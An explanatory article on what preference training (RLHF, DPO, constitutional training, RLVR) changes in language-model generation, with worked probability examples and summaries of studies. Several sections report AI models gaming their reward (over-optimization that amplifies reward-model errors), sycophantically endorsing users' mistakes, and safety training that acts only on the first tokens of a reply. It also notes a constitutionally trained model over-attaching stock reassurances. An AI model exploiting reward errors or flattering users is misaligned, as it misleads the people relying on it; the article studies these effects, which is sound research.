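# What preference training changes in language model generation and what it leaves unchanged

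## How does a language model generate text, and what is preference training?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and returns a probability for every piece of text that could come next. Companies build assistants like ChatGPT or Claude in two broad phases. They first train the network to continue a very large body of existing text, and then adjust it in several further rounds, together called post-training. Preference training is one of those rounds. People, or another AI system, judge which of several responses to the same request is better, and the training makes responses like the preferred ones more probable. The best-known form of preference training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

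Preference training clearly changes what an assistant writes, but it is harder to tell whether it also changes how the model produces text. This matters because assistants still present false statements as fact, and how to fix this depends on where in the process those statements arise.

### From probabilities to text

A language model generates text in tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The vocabulary usually contains 50,000 to 200,000 tokens (Barolo, 2026, *From Tokens to Agents*). For any prompt, the network computes a probability for each token in the vocabulary. A selection rule then picks one token, the software adds it to the end of the text, and the network runs again on the longer text. This repeats until the rule picks a special end-of-sequence token or the text reaches its maximum length. The loop never goes back to change a token, so every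 token it picks, sensible or not, stays in the input from then on.

In an illustration from Barolo, a model given the prompt "The study found that" might assign a probability of 8% to "participants" as the next token, 6% to "women", 5% to "men" and 3% to "students", with the remaining 78% spread over thousands of other tokens.

Decoding is the rule for choosing a token from these probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, here "participants", so the same prompt yields the same text every time, and that text tends to be repetitive. Sampling instead draws a token at random in proportion to its probability, so on average it picks "participants" 8 times in 100 and "students" 3 times in 100. The distribution also has a long tail of odd tokens. Each is very unlikely, but there are so many that plain sampling picks one often enough to disrupt the text.

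Most systems therefore reshape the probabilities before drawing a token. Temperature (τ) raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to one. At τ = 1 nothing changes, and "participants" is 2.7 times as likely as "students". It is about 7 times as likely at τ = 0.5, and only about 1.6 times as likely at τ = 2. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, and discards the rest. With p at 0.2 (far lower than normal), the first three words reach only 19%, so "students" is kept as well, and rescaling the remaining probabilities raises "participants" from 8% to 36%. A simpler variant, top-k, keeps a fixed number of tokens. All of these settings apply to the network's output and leave the network itself unchanged.

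### Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning

The probabilities come from pretraining. The network reads trillions of tokens of text and predicts the next token at each position. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the actual next token. If that token was "participants" and the network gave it 8%, the loss is about 2.5. At 50%, the loss would have been about 0.7. Training adjusts the network's parameters to reduce this loss. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2025) classes this as self-supervised learning, because the correct answers come from the text itself and nobody has to label it. The network produced by pretraining is called a base model.

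A base model continues a prompt rather than answering it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates this with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar for 2009, much as a scraped web page might. Tülu 3 405B is an instruct model, the assistant version that developers release after all post-training stages. It also names Bush, but then adds his dates in office and stops. Several training stages separate the two models, so the example doesn't show which stage produced the shorter answer.

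Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is usually the first of those stages. It keeps the next-token loss of pretraining but replaces the web text with example conversations. OpenAI's InstructGPT set the pattern. For its SFT stage, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) collected demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts from a team of about 40 contractors, then fine-tuned the base model GPT-3 to imitate the demonstrations token by token.

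### Learning from comparisons

Writing a good response is slow, and judging which of two responses is better is often easier. Ouyang and colleagues asked their contractors to rank between four and nine responses to the same prompt, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs per prompt. They then trained a reward model on these pairs. The reward model is a second network, built by replacing the last layer of an SFT model. It takes a prompt x and a response y and returns a single number r(x, y).

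The link between such numbers and human choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives the probability that a person prefers response y₁ to response y₂ as

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

When two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a lead of two points raises it to 88%. Training picks the reward model that makes the recorded choices most probable. Those choices are noisy, since the InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

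Reinforcement learning comes next. The language model writes a complete response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm (in this case proximal policy optimization, or PPO) adjusts the parameters so that high-scoring responses become more probable. There is no target text to imitate. The score belongs to the response as a whole, whereas SFT corrects the model at each token. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the standard objective as

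$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

Here π is the model in training and π_ref is the reference model, a frozen copy that is normally the SFT model. The KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another and is zero when they are identical. The coefficient β controls how strongly this divergence is penalized. The penalty is needed because the reward model is reliable only on text similar to its training data. Without the penalty, the language model would learn to produce odd responses that the reward model wrongly scores highly. The penalty also helps preserve variety in the output.

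In the InstructGPT evaluations, raters ranked the models, from worst to best, as plain GPT-3, GPT-3 with a carefully chosen prompt, the SFT model, and the model trained on comparisons. They preferred the final 175-billion-parameter model to plain GPT-3 in 85% of direct comparisons, which reflects the combined effect of SFT and reinforcement learning.

RLHF is laborious, as it involves several networks and constant sampling from the one in training. Rafailov and colleagues found a shortcut, direct preference optimization (DPO). The objective above has a known best solution, from which one can read off the reward of a response by comparing its probability under the trained model with its probability under the reference model. They put that expression into the Bradley–Terry formula in place of the reward. What remains is a loss that one can compute directly from a preferred response y_w and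 a rejected response y_l:

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

Suppose β is 0.1 and the model has already doubled the probability of the preferred response and halved that of the rejected one. The formula still gives only a 53% chance that the labeller would choose the preferred response, so training continues to raise its probability relative to the rejected one. The adjustment is largest for pairs that the model still ranks the wrong way round, and when the researchers removed this weighting, the language model could degenerate. In their tests on sentiment control, summarization and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as RLHF with PPO. DPO has since spread well beyond models of that size, which are small by present standards.

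### Constitutional training

A comparison does not have to come from a person. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained an assistant at Anthropic to avoid harmful responses without human labels for harm. The human guidance on harm came from a short list of written principles, called the constitution, and a few worked examples.

The researchers began with a model that earlier RLHF had trained only to be helpful, and gave it prompts designed to draw out harmful content. When asked for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi, for example, it recommended an app. The researchers then used a pre-written instruction to make the model identify what was harmful in its response, and it raised privacy and legality. They next instructed it to rewrite the response, and the new version advised against the intrusion. They repeated this critique and revision four times for each of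 about 183,000 prompts, drawing one of 16 principles at random each time. They then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the original prompts paired with the revised responses, and mixed in ordinary helpful responses to keep the model useful. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but the revisions were still generally less harmful.

Up to this point the method is SFT on text that a model wrote. Preference training starts with the comparisons. The fine-tuned model wrote two responses to each harmful prompt, and a separate feedback model received both as a multiple-choice question, along with a principle for choosing between them. The probabilities it gave to the options "(A)" and "(B)" became the label. Bai and colleagues combined these AI judgements of harm with about 135,000 human judgements of helpfulness, fitted a reward model to the mixture and ran reinforcement learning as in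 RLHF. The constitution therefore changes where the harm judgements come from, but not the procedure that turns judgements into new parameters. Like RLHF, the method can also overshoot. With too much training, the model began to attach stock reassurances to most of its responses to hostile prompts.

### Current pipelines

These papers are now old, but the stages they describe are still used. In the September 2026 edition of his book, Lambert describes post-training as SFT, then preference training, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In RLVR, an automatic check replaces the reward model. A program compares a mathematical answer with the known solution or runs code against a set of tests. *DéjàQ* (2026) writes the RLVR objective in the same form as the RLHF objective, with a reward of 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one.

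*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a complete pipeline of this type, with SFT, then DPO, then RLVR. For the 32-billion-parameter model, pretraining and its follow-up stages took about 47 days, and post-training took about 9 days, including repeated runs to find good settings. By that measure, most of the training of a modern assistant is still next-token prediction. The developers also released the model from each stage, so researchers can isolate the effect of preference training instead of comparing a base model with a finished product. The base model is still not a clean baseline, because the developers deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning in its later training data.

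RLVR is also now used for some tasks that preference training used to handle. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that the model's developers chose RLVR over RLHF because a program could check the answer to every training prompt, which avoided the need for a reward model whose errors might outweigh the training signal. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a single RLVR stage after SFT that covers chat, safety and instruction following as well as mathematics and code. The KL penalty is no longer always used either. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) notes that the final stage of Olmo 3 ran without one. A finding about an RLHF model from 2022 may therefore not hold for a model whose final training stage used a different method.

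### Hallucination and calibration

A hallucination is a plausible statement, presented as fact, that is false or that the given source does not support. A model may depart from a source it has been given, as when its summary of a company report includes a profit figure that the report contradicts or does not contain. It may also make a false statement based on what it absorbed in training, such as giving the wrong birth year for a scientist. A departure from the source is not always false, since a summary may add a true detail that the source lacks. Ouyang and colleagues used "hallucination" only for departures from a source and measured false statements about the world with a separate set of questions. They declined to call either measure a test of honesty, because such a test would require comparing the output with what the model "believes", which they could not observe.

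A model is well calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy. Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and 70 of them are right. The gap is 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20, and the model is overconfident. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average absolute gap across groups of answers with similar confidence, weighted by the number of answers in each group. If the same model also gives 100 answers at 60% confidence and 60 are right, that group has no gap and the overall ECE is 0.10. Confidence can be a probability computed from the model's tokens or a number the model states in words, and the two may differ.

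A well-calibrated model can still make many errors. A model that reports 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time has an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero, but 30 of every 100 answers are wrong. Calibrated confidence helps users decide which answers to check.

### What "the generation process" can mean

People who disagree about whether preference training changes how a model generates text often mean different things by "the generation process." They may mean the procedure of computing probabilities for the next token, picking one, appending it to the text, and repeating. They may also mean the probabilities themselves, or the computation inside the network that produces them.

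Preference training does not change the token-by-token procedure for generating text. RLHF, DPO and constitutional training all adjust the network's parameters, but the network still emits one token at a time, and the decoding rule is still set outside the network. Ouyang and colleagues say that InstructGPT and GPT-3 share an architecture and differ only in the fine-tuning.

The evidence covers both the model's next-token probabilities and the computation that produces them, but a finding about one does not show how training changed the other. Training could change the probabilities a great deal by making a small adjustment late in the network and leaving most of the earlier computation as it was. It could also rearrange the internal computation while keeping the probability of nearly every next token close to its value in the base model.

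## What can the training objective change in principle?

The RLHF objective has an exact mathematical solution, which gives the probabilities a model would have if training worked perfectly. The solution therefore shows what preference training is meant to change. Real training falls short of it in several ways.

### The best solution to the objective

For a single prompt x, the RLHF objective is

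$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

where the sum runs over every possible response y.

The best compromise between reward and penalty is to take the reference model's probability for each response, multiply it by exp(reward/β), and divide by the total so that the probabilities add up to one again:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

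To see why, rearrange this formula to give the reward, r = β log(π\*/π_ref) + β log Z, and substitute it into the objective. The reference probabilities cancel, which leaves

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(y\mid x)\big)$$

Training cannot affect Z(x), which depends only on the prompt, the reference model and the reward. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the objective has exactly one maximum, at π = π\*. *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models* (Tan, Valvoda and colleagues, 2024) gives the same derivation in reverse, from the divergence to the RLHF objective.

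Two responses with equal rewards keep the relative odds they had before training. If one response's reward is one point higher, its odds against the other rise by a factor of exp(1/β), which is about 7.4 at β = 0.5 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1.

Without a KL penalty, the best solution puts all the probability on the highest-scoring response, or on several if they tie. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) calls this distribution collapse and points out that it would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, because the objective includes only reward and no term for variety.

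### An example with three answers

Suppose a user asks what year a scientist was born. The reference model gives the correct year with probability 0.50, a wrong year with probability 0.30, and "I don't know" with probability 0.20. Let β be 0.5.

A rater who cannot spot the false year gives both years a reward of 1 and the abstention a reward of 0. The formula multiplies the probability of each year by exp(2), or about 7.4, and leaves the abstention at 0.20. After rescaling, the correct year has a probability of about 0.60, the false year 0.36 and the abstention 0.03. If the rater checks the year and gives the false one −1 instead, the probabilities are about 0.94, 0.01 and 0.05, respectively.

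| Response | Reference model | Rater misses the error (rewards 1, 1, 0) | Rater slightly prefers the false year (1, 1.2, 0) | Rater catches the error (1, −1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct year | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.94 |
| False year | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.01 |
| "I don't know" | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

The same objective, applied to the same model, therefore raises hallucination in one case and nearly removes it in another. When the rater misses the error, training makes the model answer more often, but 37.5% of the years it gives are false, the same share as before training. Lowering β does not help, because stronger optimization only removes the remaining abstentions. A model that always gave the correct year would score lower on this objective than the untrained reference model. It would earn a reward of 1 and lose about 0.35 to the penalty, for a total of 0.65, while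 the reference model scores 0.80 and the best solution scores 0.91.

The rewards also determine which tokens change. Suppose both years follow the words "She was born in" and the abstention begins with "I". If the rater misses the error, the probability of "I" as the first token falls from 20% to 3%, but the odds between the two years stay the same. If the rater catches it, the probability of the correct year after "She was born in" also rises from 62.5% to 99%. In general, the best solution multiplies the reference model's probability for each next token by the average of exp(reward/β) over the reference model's possible completions after that token, and then rescales. Text that comes much later can therefore make a token more or less likely.

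In the table's third case, a slight rater preference of 0.2 points for the false year, perhaps because the sentence around it sounds more confident, raises that year's probability from 0.36 to 0.46. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) distinguishes such systematic biases from independent rater errors, which tend to average out over many comparisons. A bias that raters share can persist into the reward model, and optimization then shifts the odds between responses. Nobody has yet measured how large this effect is in real RLHF systems. The bias can also be unrelated to truth. For example, if raters like familiar phrasing, the formula makes already common phrasing even more common.

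In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove a rule for any trait of a response, such as being false or agreeing with the user. At the optimum, the trait becomes more frequent exactly when it has a positive covariance with exp(reward/β) among the reference model's responses. The change is small when the reference model shows the trait almost always or almost never, because there is little to reweight. Since the rule depends on the exponential of the reward, a few very high-scoring false answers can make false answers more common even if they score worse on average than true ones.

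One study of sycophancy, where a model endorses a user's mistaken belief, found that on a nontrivial share of benchmark prompts, the average reward was higher for agreeing with the mistake than for correcting it. This is worse than having a rater who misses errors, because the reward favours the false answer.

### Preference training as Bayesian updating

Bayesian updating multiplies the prior probability of each possibility by how well that possibility fits the evidence. Korbak and colleagues point out that the best solution, π\*, has this form. The reference model supplies the prior, exp(reward/β) measures the fit to the evidence, and π\* is the updated distribution, or posterior. If the reward is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive and β is 1, π\* is exactly the distribution of the reference model's texts given that they are inoffensive.

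Filtering the reference model's answers could in principle produce the same distribution without any training. In the example where the rater misses the error, a filter that kept every answer with a year and a random 14% of the abstentions would yield the same probabilities of 0.60, 0.36 and 0.03. This is the clearest sense in which preference training might leave the generation process unchanged, because the ideal result is a selection from what the reference model already writes.

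However, the "evidence" here is the reward, which records approval. In the example, the posterior describes what the reference model would write given that the rater approves of it, rather than given that the statement is true.

Korbak and colleagues use the Bayesian reading to separate failures in which the reward defines the wrong target from failures in which training does not reach the target. They acknowledge that this reading does not explain why the expected reward in RLHF experiments rises roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, and that it offers little help in choosing settings such as β. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) adds that the result describes training that has converged and is only suggestive of what happens in practice.

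### DPO and comparisons made by AI

DPO has the same best solution as RLHF, because its loss is the Bradley–Terry loss with the reward written as β log(π\*/π_ref) + β log Z. The β log Z term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when the loss subtracts one response's reward from another's. Rafailov and colleagues also prove that adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best solution. In the three-answer example, rewards of 11, 11 and 10 would have the same effect as 1, 1 and 0.

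The equivalence requires the Bradley–Terry model to fit the preferences perfectly, and real comparisons cover only a tiny fraction of possible responses. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example of why limited coverage matters. Suppose there are three possible responses, and the data contain one comparison in which the first beats the second and one in which the second beats the first. If the reference model gives these two the same probability, the DPO loss is lowest whenever the trained model does too, even if each has 1% and the third response, which nobody has judged, has 98%. In a toy experiment with a single comparison, a small network trained with DPO moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data. The data alone may therefore not determine which solution DPO finds.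 When one response always beats another, the loss also keeps falling as the gap between their log-probabilities grows, with no finite point at which the gap should stop growing.

Comparisons made by an AI, as in constitutional training, enter the formula just as human ones do. *Self-Exploring Language Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) starts from the same objective and uses a small ranking model to supply the preferences. An AI judge that misses a wrong year has the same effect as a human rater who misses it, but a judge that catches errors people overlook changes the reward and therefore the result of training.

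### How far reweighting can go

A response with probability zero in the reference model stays at zero, because zero times any finite number is zero. Taken literally, this limit hardly matters, because the final step of a language model gives every token, and therefore every response, a probability above zero.

Reweighting can also make very rare responses common. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. With n at 60,000, the KL divergence from the original model is only about 10 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms). Yet if the response with the highest possible reward is one that the original model writes once in 60,000 attempts, best-of-n sampling would select it about 63% of the time. Over a 200-token response, 10 nats averages 0.05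 per token. A small average change in next-token probabilities can therefore change what the model usually produces.

However, reinforcement learning must sample a rare response before it can reinforce it. Evidence from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which is not preference training but faces the same problem, suggests that this limit matters in practice. The ideal formula raises the probability of every correct answer by the same factor. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) reports that RLVR instead strengthened correct answers that were already likely under the base model and tended to make unlikely ones even less likely. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compared which questions models could solve within a fixed number of attempts before and after RLVR. More questions lost a verified solution than gained one, but some did gain one, so training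 can bring within reach a solution that earlier samples did not contain.

### Where real training departs from the formula

The formula treats each prompt separately, as if training could set the probabilities for one question without affecting any other. But a network uses the same parameters for all prompts, so training on some comparisons changes its responses to prompts that nobody compared. This can spread useful behaviour, such as admitting uncertainty, but also superficial features, such as length. Rafailov and colleagues (2024) tested DPO models on held-out prompts and measured how well the length of a response predicted its change in probability relative to the reference model. Length predicted the change better in smaller models and in models kept closer to the reference. They suggest that a network with limited room to change relies more on simple features.

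Training also usually stops before it reaches the best solution, and other factors besides the KL penalty keep a model near its starting point. PPO, for example, limits how far the model moves from its own recent versions, which slows its departure from the original. Gao and colleagues set the KL penalty to zero in most of their reinforcement learning runs. When they added one, it affected true quality much as stopping training earlier did, though they warn that this result may depend on their settings. Practical systems also estimate the KL term from samples, and *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) cites work showing that some common implementations are biased. The β reported for a model is therefore a poor guide to how far it has moved.

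The formula sets log π\* equal to log π_ref plus reward/β minus a constant. Among large samples of text from an aligned model, those with a higher average reward should therefore have a lower average log-probability under the model before alignment. Tan and colleagues found this pattern in openly available RLHF models. It supports reweighting as an approximate description of the trained probabilities, but it doesn't show how the network computes them.

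### Over-optimizing the reward model

The formula uses the learned reward, which is only an estimate of what the raters would say. At β = 0.5, if the reward model overrates a response by one point, the odds of that response become 7.4 times what they should be. Strong optimization therefore finds and amplifies the reward model's mistakes, a problem known as over-optimization or reward hacking.

Gao and colleagues measured this in an artificial setting, because human judgements were too expensive to collect in the necessary numbers. A reward model with 6 billion parameters took the place of the human raters and labelled 100,000 comparisons. The researchers trained smaller reward models on these labels, optimized a language model against the smaller ones, and scored its responses with the large one. The large model's score first rose and then fell, even as the smaller model's score continued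 to climb. For best-of-n sampling, the curve followed

$$R = d\,(a - b\,d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$$

where a and b are fitted constants, so true quality peaks at d = a/2b. Reinforcement learning gave a similar rise and fall, with log d in place of the d inside the brackets. Larger reward models and more comparisons improved the results, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were barely better than chance.

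DPO shows the same pattern, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. Rafailov and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts and used GPT-4 to judge the summaries. Quality rose and then fell as the models moved away from the reference. When the penalty was weak, the best results came after only a quarter of the training data. The largest model was less prone to the problem than the smallest, but the researchers could not test models as large as those companies deploy.

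Later work asks how much optimization a given amount of data can support. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) prove, for a simplified model of the problem, that the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}}$$

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. Once K exceeds about log M, further optimization has nothing reliable to work with. More data helps slowly. If this law holds exactly, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the ceiling by only about 41%.

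They tested the dependence on M using 600 to 300,000 comparisons, 128 prompts that did not appear in training, and a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge. For their smallest reward model, the predicted curve explained 99.2% of the variation in peak quality. A plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the evidence for slow growth is much stronger than for the square root. The experiment selected or reweighted existing responses rather than training a language model, and it used no human judgements.

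More comparisons bring the learned reward closer to the raters' judgement, but they cannot correct errors in that judgement. When the rater in the three-answer example misses the error, the probability of the false year rises from 30% to 36%, even though the reward matches the rater's view exactly and there is no over-optimization.

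## Which words does preference training change, and could a prompt do the same?

The best solution to the RLHF objective reweights whole responses. But a model generates text one token at a time, so training can only make a response more likely by raising the probabilities of some of its tokens. Researchers can look for those tokens by running a base model and its assistant version on the same text and comparing their predictions at each position.

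### Comparing two models token by token

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, compared Llama 2 7B with its chat version, which went through SFT and then RLHF. They gave the chat model a question and let it write a full reply with greedy decoding, so every token was the chat model's most probable one. For each position, they then gave the base model the question and the reply up to that point, and checked where the chat model's token ranked in the base model's probabilities. They called the position unshifted if the token ranked first, marginal if it ranked second or third, and shifted if it ranked lower. They treated ranks two and three separately because sampling from the base model could still produce those tokens fairly often.

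Suppose the chat model opens with "Thank you for asking!" On the web, thanks rarely come straight after a question, so the base model might rank "Thank" fortieth. But once "Thank" is in the text, the base model would almost certainly rank "you" first. The method would record "Thank" as a shifted position and "you" as an unshifted one.

Over 1,000 prompts, 77.7% of positions were unshifted, 14.5% were marginal and 7.8% were shifted. Lin and colleagues repeated the test on two more pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, Llama 2 with Vicuna (an assistant made from it) and Mistral with Mistral-Instruct. They put the shifted share at 5–7% for all three pairs, slightly below the 7.8% that the Llama 2 chat figures imply.

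The shifted tokens were similar in all three pairs, and most structure the reply or set its tone. Some open it politely ("Thank", "Hello", "Great question"). Others begin a list ("Here are some", "1."), introduce a closing reminder ("Remember"), or signal caution or refusal ("However", "sorry", "cannot"). Words that carry facts mostly did not shift. In one example, the base model ranked the answer "Chihuahua" first, and did the same for details of the dog's weight and length.

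Only the Llama 2 chat model had been through preference training. Vicuna and Mistral-Instruct had only SFT, yet they shifted about as many tokens, and largely the same ones. SFT alone can therefore produce this pattern, and the experiment doesn't show how much RLHF added to it. Measuring that would require comparing an SFT model with the same model after preference training, which the Olmo 3 releases make possible.

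The token-shift method also misses some changes in probability, because it counts a token as unshifted whenever both models rank it first. In the birth-year example from the previous section, the correct year was the most probable answer before training and under all three raters. The method would count the year as unshifted every time, even though the false year's probability ranged from 0.01 to 0.46. It would also count a false year as unshifted if both models ranked it first. If the facts in a reply come mostly from the base model, many of the errors do too.

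### How a few tokens redirect a whole reply

At every position in this measurement, the base model is given the reply that the chat model has written so far and predicts only the next token. If the base model wrote the reply itself, its text would soon diverge from the chat model's. If its top choice matched the chat model's 77.7% of the time at every position, independently, it would reproduce the first ten tokens of a reply only about 8% of the time. In a 200-token reply, its top choice would differ at about 45 positions, and using a different token at any of them would change the input for every later prediction.

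Lin and colleagues report that, without help, base models repeat the question, make up further questions, add background, or answer in a way people don't like. But when the researchers gave the base model the opening "Thank you for asking! The", it went on to write the answer fluently, because those few tokens made an answer the most likely continuation.

Changing a single token can also reverse the content of a reply. Suppose a base model begins its answer to the birth-year question with "She" and gives a year, while "I", the first word of "I don't know when she was born", has a probability of 1%. Training raises "I" to 99% and changes nothing else. The base model may already favour the rest of the abstention after "I", in which case no later token is shifted. Only one token in eight has changed, but the reply is now an admission of ignorance instead of a claim. The KL divergence for this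 change is about 4.5 nats, all at the first position. Averaged over a 200-token reply, that would be only about 0.02 nats per token.

The share of shifted tokens is therefore a poor measure of how much a reply has changed. It better indicates how much the base model could already do when given suitable preceding text. "Stylistic" is also an imprecise label for some of the shifted tokens, since "however" can turn a recommendation into a warning and "cannot" can turn an answer into a refusal.

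### Where in a reply the change lies

The KL divergence between the trained model and the base model over whole responses equals the sum, across positions, of the divergences between their next-token probabilities, averaged over text that the trained model writes. We can therefore see which parts of a reply account for the divergence.

Lin and colleagues found that the base and chat models diverged less as the reply went on. The base model's average probability for the chat model's chosen token rose with position and came close to 1 near the end. After about the fifth token, the chosen token's average rank under the base model was below five.

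Part of this decline may come from the context rather than from any difference in how training treats early and late tokens. At the first token, the base model has only the question as context. By the hundredth, the context also includes the polite, well-organized reply so far, which works much like a prompt. Both models' predictions then depend on the style of that reply, so they converge.

The pattern is particularly clear on safety prompts. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) paired 330 harmful requests with harmful answers written by another model, then measured the divergence between the trained and base versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B at each token of those answers. In both families, the divergence was much higher in the first few tokens than later. Because the study compared base models with finished chat models,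 its results again combine the effects of SFT and preference training.

### Why training might change mainly the first tokens

Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, offers a mathematical explanation. The analysis assumes that each complete response has a harm score between 0 and 1, and that training reduces the expected score while paying a KL penalty for departing from the starting model. Let hₜ be the expected harm once the first t tokens are fixed, averaged over all the ways the model might continue. Young shows that position t contributes

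$$G_t=\mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}}\Big[\mathrm{Cov}_{y_t}\big(h_t,\;\nabla_\theta\log P_\theta(y_t\mid y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

to the gradient of expected harm, the quantity that tells training how to adjust the parameters θ. The second term in the covariance describes how the parameters affect the probability of each possible token. If every token at a position leads to the same expected harm, the covariance is zero, and training has no reason to prefer one token to another there.

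Suppose a model begins its reply to a harmful request with "Sure" 70% of the time and "I" 30% of the time. If every reply that begins with "Sure" is harmful and no reply that begins with "I" is, the first token determines whether the reply is harmful, so training puts pressure only on that token. Young calls the point after which nothing can affect the harm score the "harm horizon", and in this example it comes after the first token.

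Real replies rarely have such a sharp horizon, because a model can begin a refusal and then comply. Young therefore also measures how much of the variance in harm each position accounts for. If "Sure" leads to harm 90% of the time and "I" 10% of the time, the first token accounts for about 60% of the variance, and later tokens account for the rest. Under some technical conditions, the gradient at a position is at most a constant times the square root of the variance it accounts for. When training puts only a small weight on harm, the KL divergence from the base model at that position is at most roughly proportional to the same variance. Training should therefore change the model little at positions that account for little of the variance.

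This last step treats each position as if it had its own parameters, but a language model uses the same parameters at every position. Young works through this case in an appendix. Training that changes the first token's probabilities can therefore change those of later tokens too, but beyond the harm horizon these additional changes are uncorrelated with harm. Late in a harmful reply, then, the trained model may differ from the base model, but it should be no more likely to break off and refuse, which researchers could test.

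Young concludes that standard objectives cannot make safety training affect the later part of a reply, however good the optimization. This conclusion depends on the early part of the reply determining whether it is harmful, which varies from prompt to prompt. It also depends on the reward model, whose scores may differ from the true harm. The analysis covers only output probabilities, not changes inside the network, where other researchers have found a single direction that largely controls refusal.

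The covariance formula holds for any score of a complete response, including factual accuracy. In the birth-year example, training changes the probability of the year itself, however late it appears in the response, only if the rater can tell the two years apart. Shallow changes therefore result partly from the limits of what the reward measures.

### Training that reaches further along the reply

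Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, report a change that persists past the first tokens. They trained reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. They first used a short round of SFT to teach the models to assess a request, identify any harmful intent, justify a decision and then refuse. They then used reinforcement learning with separate rewards for recognizing harmful intent in the reasoning, keeping both reasoning and answer free of harmful content, making the two consistent, and offering useful alternatives. The KL divergence from the starting model stayed high throughout the reply on safety prompts but remained low on general prompts.

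A comparison with a simpler reward helps explain why. Training a 7-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning with one reward for a safe response raised the safety score for final answers from about 72 to 99 out of 100, but raised the score for the reasoning only from 25 to 27. With the separate rewards, the answer score was again about 99, but the reasoning score reached 78.

This is evidence against the idea that safety training must be shallow. But it fits Young's formula, because a reward that depends on the reasoning gives training a signal throughout the reply. The SFT round had already taught the model a new order of steps, so reinforcement learning may not account for all of the sustained change.

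The study is also not a direct test of preference training. The starting model had already been through post-training, and the researchers describe their rewards as verifiable, although in practice GPT-4o scored the responses against written guidelines. This resembles the AI feedback in constitutional training, except that GPT-4o scored each response instead of choosing between two.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

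If training changes few tokens and the facts come mostly from the base model, the model may not learn much from that training. Zhou and colleagues suggested this in 2023, when they introduced LIMA, a good assistant trained with SFT on only 1,000 examples. According to their superficial alignment hypothesis, a model acquires its knowledge and abilities almost entirely in pretraining, and later training mostly teaches it which format to use when responding to people.

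LIMA's small training set is only indirect evidence that the base model could already behave like an assistant, since a few examples could in principle change a model a great deal. LIMA also used no preference training. A more direct test is to leave the parameters unchanged and test whether a prompt can produce the same behaviour. If a base model behaves like an assistant when its prompt includes a few examples, it already had that ability, and training only made the behaviour the default.

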